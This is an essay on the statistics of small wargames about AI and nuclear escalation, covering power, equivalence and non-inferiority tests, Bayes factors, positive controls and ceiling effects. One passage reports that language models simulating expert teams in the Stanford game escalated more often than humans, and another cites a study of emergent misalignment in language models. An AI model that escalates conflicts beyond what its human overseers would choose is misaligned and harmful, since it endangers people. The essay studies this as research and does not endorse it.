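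Treating the minimum detectable effect as a limit on the true effect can even make stronger evidence for an effect look like stronger evidence against it. Imagine two games with 29 players each, in which the average risk rating is half a point higher in the arm that reads about AI. In one game the players mostly agree with one another, with an SD of 0.8 points, and in the other they differ widely, with an SD of 1.6. The first game has a minimum detectable effect of 0.8 points and the second 1.7, so the first might appear to offer better evidence that AI makes no difference. But its p-value is about 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the second, so it offers more evidence of a difference. Confidence intervals avoid this mistake. The interval runs from −0.1 to 1.1 points in the first game and from −0.7 to 1.7 in the second, so the first excludes more of the large effects but barely includes zero.

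Some power calculations made after an experiment are still useful. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that the usual warnings concern calculations that take the effect size from the completed study, and that other critics have cautioned against extending them to all calculations made after the data are in. The figure of 1.04 SD comes from the number of players alone, so it would have been the same before the games. It is a reasonable way to judge a design when researchers have not published intervals, but published intervals are better because they also use the data.

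### What low power does to significant results

Gelman and Carlin argue that low power is a problem for significant results as well as null ones. A small study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so when the true effect is modest, the significant estimates are the ones that chance has inflated. They therefore consider it a mistake to find a significant result more impressive because the study was small.

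If the true effect were 12 percentage points, as in the earlier example, a game with arms of 14 and 15 would have a standard error of about 18.6 points. A difference would have to be at least 36 points to be significant, which is three times the true effect. On average, the significant results would show a difference of about 45 points, nearly four times the true effect. About one in twenty of them would also point the wrong way, suggesting that AI makes players less likely to strike.

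Gelman and Carlin use "exaggeration ratio" for the average overstatement and "type S error rate" for the share of significant results with the wrong sign. Both depend on power. At 80 percent power, significant estimates are only about 12 percent too large on average, and they almost never have the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50 percent power, and wrong signs below about 10 percent.

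Gelman and Carlin discuss a published study of American women that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between different stages of the menstrual cycle. The p-value was 0.035, which implies a standard error of about 8.1 points. They noted that Barack Obama's support had moved by only seven points during the 2012 campaign, and judged that a true difference of two points was at the upper end of what was plausible. If the true difference was two points, the study had 6 percent power. A significant result would have a 24 percent chance of having the wrong sign, and would overstate the effect almost tenfold on average. Another study they discuss had 2,972 respondents, which was still far too few because the effect being studied, a difference in the proportion of girls among people's children, was probably well under one percentage point.

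In the one significant comparison in the CSIS games, players who knew less about the rival's AI chose a stronger military response in round three. If CSIS compared averages, a difference under about 0.76 SD would not have been statistically significant, so any significant difference had to look large, whatever the true effect. The direction may well be right, but the size of the difference is a poor basis for predicting how a real government would behave or for planning the next experiment. A researcher who took an inflated estimate at face value would recruit too few players to confirm the effect. The same caution applies to small studies that report that AI makes crises worse.

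Researchers disagree about how much to worry that a significant result has the wrong sign (a type S error). Lakens and colleagues note that the type S error rate depends on an assumed true effect, so a sceptic who dislikes a finding can always assume a tiny effect and declare the result unreliable. This objection is serious in research on AI and escalation, where there are almost no earlier estimates to constrain the assumption. Lakens and colleagues prefer to report the critical effect size, the smallest difference that could have been significant (0.76 SD in the CSIS case), because it gives the same warning without assuming a true effect. In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, a reply that accompanies Lakens (2025), Gelman says that the calculations are mainly for understanding results that someone has selected because they were significant, and he still recommends them for that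 purpose.

In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) analysed about 180,000 studies from 16 collections covering medicine, economics, political science and other fields. After adjusting for the tendency to publish significant results, they found that a significant result usually has the right sign but often would not be significant again if the study were repeated exactly. So if a second small wargame fails to reproduce an effect from the first, that is weak evidence that the effect was never there.

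### How common low power is in political science

Low statistical power is a problem throughout political science, including its small literature of wargames on AI and escalation. *Quantitative Political Science Research Is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the problem in the field, covers over 16,000 statistical tests reported in some 2,000 articles across 46 research areas. The median test had about 10 percent power to detect the typical effect in its own literature, and only about one test in ten had at least 80 percent power.

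To calculate a test's power, the researchers needed an estimate of the true effect from outside the test itself, so they used meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies of the same question. Arel-Bundock and colleagues' 2022 version describes 351 meta-analyses, covering 16,649 tests on subjects such as election campaigns, foreign aid and the link between natural resources and conflict. For each question, they averaged all the estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones, and treated the average as the true effect. A test had at least 80 percent power if its standard error was smaller than that average divided by 2.8, the same rule that gives the minimum detectable effect.

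The researchers consider this method generous because journals tend to publish significant results, which inflates the average effect and makes the tests look more powerful than they are. Two other methods that correct more strongly for this gave even lower power. When the researchers multiplied every effect by five, a third of the tests still had less than 50 percent power, so the results do not depend on the typical effects being tiny.

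The significant results erred in the ways Gelman and Carlin had predicted. Of the 7,775 significant estimates, 15 percent had the opposite sign from the average for their question. Among those with the same sign, the median estimate was three times the average for its question.

Even specialists have overestimated how many studies have adequate power. Arel-Bundock and colleagues surveyed 131 authors from *Political Analysis*, the field's methods journal, who guessed on average that 43 percent of tests had at least 80 percent power. The true share was about 11 percent. If people who write about statistical methods overestimate power this much, officials reading a think tank's report are unlikely to notice the problem. Political scientists also seldom report power calculations, according to Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), who describe recent improvements in the field's methods as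 closer to a partial reform than a revolution.

Most research areas had a median power below 10 percent, but a substantial share were above 80 percent, probably because some fields study larger and more consistent effects. Nobody knows which group research on AI and escalation belongs to.

In *The Power of Science*, Wang, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) analyse about 748,000 estimates from five disciplines and argue against judging a study's power by the average from a meta-analysis, which can be a poor guide to the true effect in any one study. If a treatment has a positive effect in some settings and a negative one in others, the average may be close to zero, and every study will seem badly underpowered even if it had ample power to detect the effect in its own setting. AI may well have mixed effects of this kind. Such variation may also explain some of the 15 percent of significant estimates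 with the "wrong" sign, since an estimate can differ from the average without being an error.

Wang and colleagues prefer to measure power against the conventional benchmarks for small and medium effects, which are 0.2 and 0.5 SD when comparing two groups. By that standard, political science looks much better, with median power above 80 percent for medium effects, although it is still low for small ones. The CSIS games, with 29 players, still had only about 25 percent power at best to detect a medium effect, and that figure does not account for the players having talked to one another.

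## Equivalence tests: how to show that an effect is negligible

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that AI has no effect, and a very small experiment will rarely contradict that. An equivalence test starts by assuming that AI changes behaviour by an amount that matters. The researcher can call the effect negligible only if the data contradict that assumption, so a small, noisy experiment no longer makes the effect easier to dismiss.

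The test requires the researcher to decide how small an effect could be and still matter. This threshold is called the smallest effect of interest, and the researcher should set it before seeing the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a school district about to try out a reading app. The district decides in advance that a gain of less than 0.2 SD would not justify the licence fees and teachers' time. Its margin is then 0.2 SD, and it would treat any effect between −0.2 and 0.2 SD as negligible.

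### The two one-sided tests

The usual method comes from drug regulation. The maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient into the blood as the original. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, split the problem into two ordinary tests, one for each end of the margin.

In the imaginary wargame about a naval standoff, for example, twenty players produced a gap of 0.8 rungs between the arms, with a standard error of 0.89. The defence ministry cared about shifts of half a rung or more.

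1. The first test assumes that AI lowers the average response by at least half a rung. The observed gap is (0.8 + 0.5) / 0.89 ≈ 1.45 standard errors above that bound, which gives a p-value of 0.08.
2. The second test assumes that AI raises the average response by at least half a rung. To contradict this, the gap would have to be well below 0.5. It is above 0.5, and the p-value is 0.63.
3. The researcher can declare the effect negligible only if both p-values are below 0.05. Neither is.

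In the game with 2,000 players, the gap was 0.05 rungs, with a standard error of 0.089. This is 6.1 standard errors above the lower bound and 5.0 below the upper one, so both p-values are less than one in a million. The ministry can conclude that any effect is smaller than half a rung.

A 90 percent confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, both tests are significant. The interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.4 rungs in the small game and from −0.1 to 0.2 in the large one. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test uses a 5 percent threshold at its own end. The chance of wrongly declaring an effect negligible is still no more than 5 percent, since the true effect cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

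Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that an effect can be both statistically significant and negligible. With 20,000 players, a gap of 0.1 rungs would be highly significant but well inside the ministry's margin. The small game's result is neither statistically significant nor statistically equivalent to zero, and Lakens calls such results undetermined.

Lakens also works through a real case. A small psychology experiment had reported that people who had looked at organic food made harsher moral judgments. Another team repeated it with 184 people and got averages of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. The team's margin was 0.384 points, based on the effect that the original experiment had a one-in-three chance of detecting. Lakens calculated p-values of 0.001 and 0.004 for the two tests, so the new data rule out an effect larger than the margin.

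Before equivalence tests became standard, drug researchers often accepted a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence if the study's estimated power was at least 80 percent. Schuirmann showed that this rule has the same flaw as treating the minimum detectable effect as a limit. When two studies find the same difference, the rule can lead researchers to accept equivalence in the less precise study and reject it in the more precise one. The two one-sided tests avoid this problem.

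Political scientists have had this advice for over a decade. In *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, Rainey (2014) called arguing for no effect from a non-significant estimate "quite weak" and recommended using 90 percent intervals instead. In an earlier talk, *Testing Hypotheses of No Meaningful Effect* (2013), Rainey discussed the claim that negative campaigning keeps people from voting only if it concerns the candidate they prefer. The interval for the supposedly missing effect reached 9 percent.

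The advice has had little influence. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined the abstracts of 39,820 statistical articles in political science since 2010. Only 0.42 percent claimed to rule out a meaningful effect, with either an equivalence test or a tight interval. In international relations the share was 0.33 percent, or about 16 of 4,875 articles.

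### What 29 players can rule out

Suppose the two arms of the CSIS wargames had given exactly the same average risk rating. With 14 and 15 players, the standard error is 0.37 SD, and the 90 percent interval is

0 ± 1.70 × 0.37 ≈ ±0.63 SD

So even if both arms had the same mean rating, the result would exclude only effects larger than 0.63 SD. On a six-point scale with an SD of one point, that result would be consistent with AI raising the ratings of six players in ten by a full level. Any difference between the arms would shift the interval and move one end further from zero.

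The games therefore could not have passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.5 SD, whatever the players did. Schuirmann noted that above a certain standard error, even an observed difference of zero cannot show equivalence. Passing requires at least about 23 players per arm for a margin of 0.5 SD and about 137 for 0.2 SD, and even then the two averages must be nearly equal.

These figures also assume that players decide independently. If CSIS used four rooms and choices within a room were correlated at 0.1, comparing the room averages would widen the interval around a perfect tie to about ±1.4 SD.

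To have an 80 percent chance of passing when the true effect is zero, a study needs

players per arm = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

with the margin in SD units. The first number is the 5 percent threshold for a one-sided test. The second is larger than the 0.84 in the formula for the minimum detectable effect because either test can fail. The researcher accepts a total failure rate of 20 percent, which leaves 10 percent for each test.

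| Margin | Players per arm, equivalence test | Players per arm, non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 69 | 50 |
| 0.2 SD | 429 | 310 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,713 | 1,237 |

Discussion among players also raises the required sample size. If players sit in rooms of seven and choices within a room have a correlation of 0.1, the 429 players per arm become nearly 690. If AI has a real but negligible effect of 0.1 SD and the margin is 0.2 SD, a study needs about 1,240 players per arm, because the effect is already halfway to the margin.

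### When only one direction is dangerous

The last column of the table applies when the only question is whether AI makes crises more dangerous. A government asking this may not mind if AI makes leaders calmer, so it needs only the second of the two tests, which tries to rule out a harmful increase. This is called a non-inferiority test, after trials meant to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not meaningfully worse than the existing one.

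A study passes if the upper end of its 90 percent interval is below the margin, no matter how low the lower end is. Only one test has to succeed, so the required sample falls by more than a quarter, from 429 per arm to about 310 for a margin of 0.2 SD. The upper end stays the same, so a study that finds no difference between groups of 14 and 15 players still cannot rule out increases of up to 0.63 SD.

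However, a small game can pass the test by chance. If the players who read about AI happened to be 0.2 SD less aggressive than the others, the upper end of the confidence interval would be 0.43 SD, and the game would pass with a margin of 0.5. If the true effect is as large as the margin, the chance of passing is at most 5 percent. This limit no longer holds if the researchers choose the direction of the one-sided test after seeing the results.

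An increase in caution can also matter. The British MPs whom Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed were about nine points less willing to cross Putin's red line when a computer would launch automatically. This effect would be classed as harmless in a test only for greater aggression. But a leader who expects automation to make opponents back down has a reason to automate, so a study of deterrence should test for effects in both directions.

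### How far a null result should move a reader

A null result that fails an equivalence test can still carry some information. To measure it, compare how often a null result would occur if AI had no effect, which is 95 percent of the time, with how often it would occur if AI had an effect of a given size. The second figure is one minus the power:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / (1 − power)

A ratio of 1 means that a null result was equally likely whether or not AI has the effect, so it should change nobody's mind. The table gives the ratios for a game with 14 and 15 players. The last column is for a reader who initially thought that no effect and the effect in the first column were equally likely.

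| Effect compared with no effect | Power | Likelihood ratio | Reader's probability of no effect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 8% | 1.03 | 51% |
| 0.5 SD | 25% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 1 SD | 75% | 3.8 | 79% |

So the null result from the games is some evidence against a very large effect but almost none against a small one, such as a shift of 0.2 SD.

Several null results together are stronger evidence than one, because the ratios from independent studies multiply. Ten such games, all null, would give a ratio of about 11 against an effect of 0.5 SD but only 1.4 against an effect of 0.2 SD. The calculation is valid only if researchers report every game they ran.

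Abadie, in *Statistical Non-Significance in Empirical Economics*, argues that a null result is often more informative than a significant one. Economists often have large datasets and seldom have much reason to believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they expect a significant result and are surprised by a null one. At 99 percent power and a 5 percent significance level, a null result is 95 times as likely when the effect is zero as when it is the size the test was designed to detect. This argument depends on high power, so it gives no support to a null result from 29 players.

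The ratio also has a weakness, because it treats all null results alike. Suppose the arm that read about AI was 0.6 SD more aggressive than the other. With 29 players that difference is not significant, yet the data are about three and a half times more likely if the true effect is 0.5 SD than if it is zero. If the same arm was 0.3 SD less aggressive, the data are about seven times more likely if the true effect is zero than if it is 0.5 SD. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) makes the general point that a null result can be substantial evidence for no effect even when the study had low power, and no evidence at all even when it had high power.

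### Bayes factors and the effect they assume

Comparing zero with exactly 0.5 SD is artificial, because nobody who fears AI's influence predicts one precise number. A Bayes factor compares "no effect" with a range of possible effects, giving more weight to those the theory makes more plausible. It measures how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than the other. By convention, a factor above 3 in favour of no effect is substantial evidence for it, a factor below 1/3 is substantial evidence for the theory, and anything in between is weak evidence.

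Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, recommends Bayes factors because they can separate evidence for no effect from data that are too noisy to tell. In one example, a theory predicts that a bad mood will lower scores on a learning task by up to 20 percentage points. If the average scores in both moods are identical and the standard error of the difference is 10 points, the data are only 1.7 times more likely under no effect than under the theory, so even identical averages are weak evidence that mood makes no difference.

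The difficulty is deciding what the theory predicts. One of the options Dienes describes is a half-normal curve, which treats small effects as the most plausible and larger ones as steadily less so. The researcher sets its width to the rough size of effect that the theory leads one to expect. If 14 and 15 players gave identical averages, the Bayes factors would be:

| Rough size of effect the theory predicts | Bayes factor in favour of no effect |
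|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 1.1 |
| 0.5 SD | 1.7 |
| 1 SD | 2.9 |
| 2 SD | 5.5 |

Every row uses the same data. A theory that predicts huge effects fits the data poorly when none appears, so a researcher can make a null result look strong by assuming that the opposing theory predicts huge effects. To pass the conventional threshold of 3 here, the researcher would have to assume that AI typically shifts behaviour by more than one standard deviation.

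Dienes's remedy is to base the prediction on other facts. For example, in a study of whether imagining a golf swing improves it, the benefit of real practice is a sensible upper limit. In research on AI and crises, the upper limit could be the 12-point effect of full automation in Schwartz and Horowitz's British survey. Suppose all increases between 0 and 12 points in the share of players who order a strike are equally plausible, and about half the players in each arm of a 29-player game order a strike. The Bayes factor is then 1.07, which is hardly any evidence.

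Bayes factors and equivalence tests can give different results, partly because the usual Bayes factor tests whether an effect is exactly zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is too small to matter. *Decisions About Equivalence* reports simulations in which the two one-sided tests never indicated equivalence when samples were small, whereas Bayes factors did so more readily. For a claim about safety, the two one-sided tests seem the better default because they are stricter, with a Bayes factor reported beside them.

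Published null results often fail to show that an effect is negligible by either method. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, reanalysed 15 cancer biology effects that the original researchers had treated as null and a replication project had retested. The project counted a replication as successful if both results were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met that criterion. Only four passed an equivalence test in both studies, even with a generous margin of 0.74 SD, and both Bayes factors exceeded 3 for only one. Reaching 11 successes with the equivalence test would have required a margin of more than 2 SD.

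Other fields show the same pattern. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 55 non-significant effects from 12 studies. One in five of the Bayes factors supported no effect. About three quarters were inconclusive, and most of those leaned towards an effect. In *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) reproduced the estimates behind 135 claims of no effect in leading economics journals. Between 36 and 63 percent of the estimates failed lenient equivalence tests.

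### Is the margin arbitrary?

The main objection to equivalence tests is that somebody has to choose the margin, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. Campbell and Gustafson (2018) explain in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* that the test has little power if the margin is too small, and that passing it is meaningless if the margin is too large.

Fixing the margin before the data come in prevents the worst abuse, which is choosing a margin just wide enough to contain an interval the researcher has already seen. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, reports margins of this kind but calls them "exclusion bounds". These bounds show which effects the data rule out, but not that smaller effects are negligible. The 0.63 SD for a 29-player tie is an exclusion bound because it comes from the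 number of players, and nobody has argued that a shift of 0.6 SD in a nuclear crisis would be harmless.

A margin chosen in advance can still be a bad one, so it also needs a justification. Lakens and Dienes disagree about what can justify it. Lakens suggests that when neither theory nor practice supplies a margin, researchers can use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 people per arm, this would be about 0.41 SD. Dienes holds that the margin must come from the subject being studied, not from a general default. Clinical researchers who study depression, for example, treat three points on a standard rating scale as the smallest change that matters.

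Dienes is more convincing on AI and escalation. Under Lakens's rule, a game with groups of 14 and 15 players would get a margin of about 1.1 SD, and the researchers with the fewest players would have the easiest standard to meet. Lakens acknowledges that a margin based on resources cannot show that an effect is too small to matter to anyone else. Schuirmann left the choice of margin to experts in medicine, "not the statistician". The equivalent experts here would be people who understand what a given increase in escalation would lead to.

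Such people could base the margin on consequences. Suppose a defence ministry believes that leaders would order a strike in 20 percent of crises of a certain kind, and it would tolerate at most one additional strike per 20 such crises, a margin of 5 percentage points. A non-inferiority test with that margin needs about 790 players per arm. With 29 players and the same 20 percent in both arms, the interval would extend to an increase of about 25 points, so the result would not rule out that the share of leaders ordering a strike more than doubles.

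A researcher who names a margin accepts some increase in the risk of nuclear war, but so does one who reports "no effect" after an ordinary significance test without saying how large an increase that allows. In a game with 29 players, any difference below about 0.76 SD counts as "no effect". Some readers will object to naming a margin because they think no increase is tolerable. If they are right, no feasible wargame can show that AI is safe in this respect.

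Reporting the whole interval lets readers apply their own margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends printing the 90 percent interval next to the margin, because this also shows how close the decision was and the direction of any remaining difference. A good example is *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), which measured whether job seekers care more about safeguards, such as a right to appeal, when a hiring algorithm makes more errors. Four of the five safeguards met the preregistered margin of 0.05. The study also reports a stricter margin of 0.03, which only two of those four met, and the other two missed it by less than 0.003.

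The wording should include the conditions that the number depends on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of why language models misbehave after certain kinds of training, describes one of its null results as a "bounded absence", meaning that any effect is smaller than 0.4 SD on that measure and at that sample size. The paper also notes that the 195 test items came from only 75 prompts, so the bound is looser than it appears. Lakens points out that two studies can find the same gap in scale points but have different SDs, so a margin of 0.5 SD may stand for one rung in the first and half a rung in the second. A ministry that judges escalation by rungs should therefore set its margin in those units.

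The margin also has to apply to the right quantity, because opposite responses can cancel out in an average. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) also notes this problem. Suppose AI makes half of all leaders more aggressive by 1 SD and the other half more cautious by 1 SD. The average would stay the same, so a large enough study would pass any equivalence test of the average. But the share of leaders whose response is more than 2 SD above the old average would rise from about 2 percent to 8 percent. If the fear is that a few leaders will order a strike, researchers should set the margin on the share who do so.

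## Whether the experiment could have shown an effect: controls, ceilings and small elite samples

Even a very large wargame could pass an equivalence test simply because its design could not have shown an effect. If 1,000 players skim past the one sentence in their briefing that mentions AI, players in every arm will behave alike and the confidence interval will be narrow. The same will happen if the adversary's attack is so devastating that every player orders the strongest response available. Power calculations do not account for these problems, because they assume that the treatment reached the players and that their responses could change.

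### Assay sensitivity

Such a game lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The definition comes from a guideline on control groups that the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agree on common standards, endorsed in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it in 2001 as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*.

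Unlike a positive result, a finding of no difference between two treatments does not show that the trial could have detected one. Two painkillers may give patients the same relief because both work, or because neither worked in that trial.

The FDA applies the same reasoning to safety. For example, a trial may aim to show that a drug does not raise blood pressure by more than a stated amount. It is then critical to know whether the trial could have detected a rise that large. A researcher who reports that AI does not make escalation more likely is making the same kind of safety claim.

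Regulators usually infer assay sensitivity from history. If similar trials regularly detected drugs that work, a new trial run in the same way could probably have detected one too. But for some conditions, such as depression, even well-run trials often fail to show that effective drugs beat a placebo, partly because many patients improve on the placebo. Researchers can then add a positive control, an arm that receives a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new drug does not, the null result is evidence against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has failed and provides little evidence about either drug.

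Wargames on AI are in a worse position than antidepressant trials because there are hardly any similar past games to consult. The CSIS games had no positive control and no arm without AI. The closest thing to a positive control was Purple's wider attack in round three, after which risk ratings rose in both arms. The ratings could therefore respond to events, at least very dramatic ones, but they may not have been sensitive enough to respond to a few lines in an intelligence estimate.

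Ideally, a positive control is about as strong as the smallest effect researchers want to rule out. In a small game, giving the control its own arm can reduce statistical power. If CSIS had divided its 29 players among three arms instead of two, the minimum detectable effect between any two arms would have risen from 1.04 SD to about 1.3 SD. Varying something else later in the same game loses less power, because every player contributes to both comparisons.

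### Did the players notice?

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether participants took in the difference between the arms. After a game about an AI weapon, for example, the researcher can ask each player how accurate the briefing said the weapon was. The question should come after the players make their decisions, because asking earlier would draw their attention to the weapon.

Inattention sharply reduces an experiment's power to detect an effect. Suppose information about AI shifts the choices of players who notice it by 0.5 SD, but only half of the players notice it. The average effect falls to 0.25 SD, and the experiment needs about 250 players per arm instead of 63 to reach 80 percent power.

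Dropping players who fail the check can undo the random assignment. People may remember a briefing about a computer that launches nuclear weapons better than one about an ordinary chain of command. If so, the computer arm would keep some inattentive players like those dropped from the other arm. Reporting the share who passed in each arm is safer.

Recorded discussions can also show what players noticed. In both CSIS rooms, players talked about Purple's automated warning systems, so they knew that Purple had AI. But players can remember a fact without believing it. An officer who has seen many weapons fall short of their test results may read that a new one is 95 percent accurate and plan for much less.

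### The Stanford wargame's partial positive control

Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas's archive record of the Stanford wargame, *AI GONE AWRY Game*, dates the game from August 2023 to November 2024. In the first move, Lamparth and colleagues found no effect of the AI weapon's accuracy or its crew's training on the rules that teams recommended for using it, but they found an effect of China's posture in the second move. The posture result serves as a control, although the game's designers did not present it as one.

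China behaved very differently in the two versions. In one, American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi Jinping called the time ripe for reunification with Taiwan, and China declared the seas around the island its internal waters and moved to take control of the airspace. In the other, China called for calm and its vessels withdrew from the area around the American carrier group. The teams responded differently to the two versions, so the briefing must have influenced them, and the menu of actions was able to record the difference.

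The effect of posture is still only a partial control. A superpower's claim to the air and sea around Taiwan is a much stronger treatment than a line about a weapon's test results, so an experiment that detects the effect of the first may miss the effect of the second. The posture effect appeared in the second move, where teams chose among diplomatic, economic and military responses. It cannot show that the first move's seven options for rules of engagement could have revealed an effect. By the second move, the weapon had already misfired, so its accuracy in earlier tests may have seemed irrelevant.

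On paper, the accuracy treatment gave some teams a system with at least three times the error rate of the other teams' system. Some teams read that it assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 percent. But every team also read that the system had met all its testing requirements and would improve combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent if it ran on its own. These assurances may have made the lower accuracy figure less worrying. The surveys before and after the game, as Lamparth and colleagues describe them, covered the players' expertise, age, gender and education. A question about the accuracy figure would have shown whether the teams had taken it in.

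The experiment also had too few teams to detect differences smaller than about 40 percentage points. Even if the groups had tied exactly, the 90 percent interval would have extended about 24 points in each direction. The design could have addressed the more interesting question of whether poor accuracy matters mainly when the crew is badly trained, but each combination of accuracy and training had only about 12 teams. The game could be expected to detect such a pattern only if the effect of accuracy differed by at least about 80 points between well-trained and badly trained crews.

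An earlier version of the results, which Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024, covered 107 experts in 21 teams. Its entry for accuracy was "No Effect" with an asterisk, which meant that there was a tendency towards an effect but the result was statistically limited. The later version, with 214 experts, has no asterisk on that entry.

If the tendency was a difference with a p-value of 0.10, the gap among 21 teams would be about 36 percentage points for an action that half the teams choose. The same gap among 48 teams would have been significant, with a p-value of about 0.01, so the gap probably shrank to less than 28 points. This is some evidence against a very large effect of accuracy, but a true effect of 20 points would fit both sets of results, so the warning in the asterisk still applies to the larger sample.

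### Counting non-significant differences as matches

Lamparth and colleagues also compared the experts with language models that simulated whole teams. For each of 21 possible actions, they tested whether the experts and a model chose it equally often, and they counted a non-significant difference as a match. By this count, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the counts are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers could apply the same method to any model.

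A match may mean only that there were too few teams to detect a difference. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the two frequencies can differ by nearly 18 percentage points without reaching significance. If the experts fired on Chinese vessels in half their games and a model did so in two thirds, the action would count as a match. With only five human teams, the gap could be as large as 45 points, so a researcher could make a model look more human by recruiting fewer humans. Showing that a model matches the experts would require the interval for the difference to fall inside a margin chosen in advance, as in any equivalence test.

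In the version with 107 experts, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 matched them on 8. Doubling the human sample should have made matches rarer if nothing else had changed. Matches became more common, so presumably either the experts' average choices moved closer to the models' or the simulations changed.

The count also weights every action equally, so agreement about gathering domestic intelligence matters as much as agreement about opening fire. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this. When they examined each action separately, they found the models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move.

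They also compared humans and models with randomly generated answers, because these are clearly unlike human decisions. This is a kind of positive control for the claim of similarity, since a method that could not separate people from random choices would be useless. But it is an easy test, because a method could pass it without being able to tell a cautious team from an aggressive one, which is the difference that matters for escalation.

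### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when participants already answer so near the top of a scale that a treatment cannot raise their answers much. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. Suppose 20 players rate a threat from 1 to 5, and 16 of them answer 5 while the other four answer 4. If news of a rival's AI then raised every player's alarm by one level, only four could report the increase, and the average would rise by 0.2 instead of 1.

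One measure in the Stanford game was close to its ceiling. Of the human teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94 percent did so again in the second. If some feature of the AI weapon raised this share to 100 percent, an arm of 24 such teams would gain only one or two aggressive second moves, a difference no test could distinguish from chance.

The scoring helps explain why the share was so high. Lamparth and colleagues classified 12 of the 14 options for the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory. In the first move, letting the AI choose targets and fire counted as aggressive, but so did leaving both decisions to humans. The most likely effect of a warning about poor accuracy is that teams take control away from the AI, but a team that did so would get the same score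 as one that let the AI fire at will. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare humans with models. It would be a poor way to test whether a weapon's accuracy affects escalation.

Researchers sometimes explain a null result by a ceiling effect. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes three British surveys about a Russian invasion of Estonia. In the first, in September 2023, 800 respondents read a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit one in which either Putin or a computer would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted that the automated threat would make people see Russia as more dangerous, want more military spending and be less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. None of these differences was significant.

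Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that floors and ceilings help explain this. Any explicit nuclear threat made people see Russia as very threatening and left little support for disarmament, so it hardly mattered who would launch. That is plausible, but they also argue that the result shows that automating an explicit threat has fewer drawbacks for the country making it than moving from a vague threat to an automated one. This does not follow if responses were already near the ends of the scales, because the British public might have become much more hostile without the survey registering it.

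The survey had a positive control for these questions, because the answers shifted when the threat went from vague to explicit. But this shows only that ratings could rise from a calmer starting point. Testing for a ceiling requires a condition worse than the automated threat, such as a scenario in which Russia has already used a nuclear weapon. If people then give higher ratings, their ratings of the automated threat had room to rise, and the null result is evidence that automation adds little. It would also help to report how many respondents chose the top answer in each arm, since an average can hide a cluster of answers at the top of the scale.

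Wargame designers can check for ceilings in a trial run. If nearly every player orders a strike, the designers can make the opening provocation milder until some players order one and others hold back.

### What 117 members of parliament could show

For their third survey, in October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz worked with the polling company YouGov to reach 117 members of the House of Commons. Small samples are normal in research on political elites because there are so few people to ask. Their results were:

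| Question | Vague threat | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
| Reluctance to cross the red line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18 points, significant |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

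The effects in the last column differ slightly from the gaps between the averages, probably because some MPs skipped questions.

The null result in the first row is more informative than most. Compared with the vague threat, the explicit threats raised the MPs' estimates by 3.62 points when Putin would decide and 4.45 points when a computer would. Both differences were significant, so this question could detect a change of about four points. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the null result because the answers averaged just under 40 percent, far from either end of the scale, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not suggest one for the MPs.

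The published p-values allow a rough confidence interval. Both of these differences have reported p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If the comparison between the two explicit threats had a similar standard error, its 95 percent interval would run from about −3.4 to 4.5 points. The MPs' answers would then be compatible with an effect of 3 or 4 points, but very hard to reconcile with one as large as the 12 points in the first public survey.

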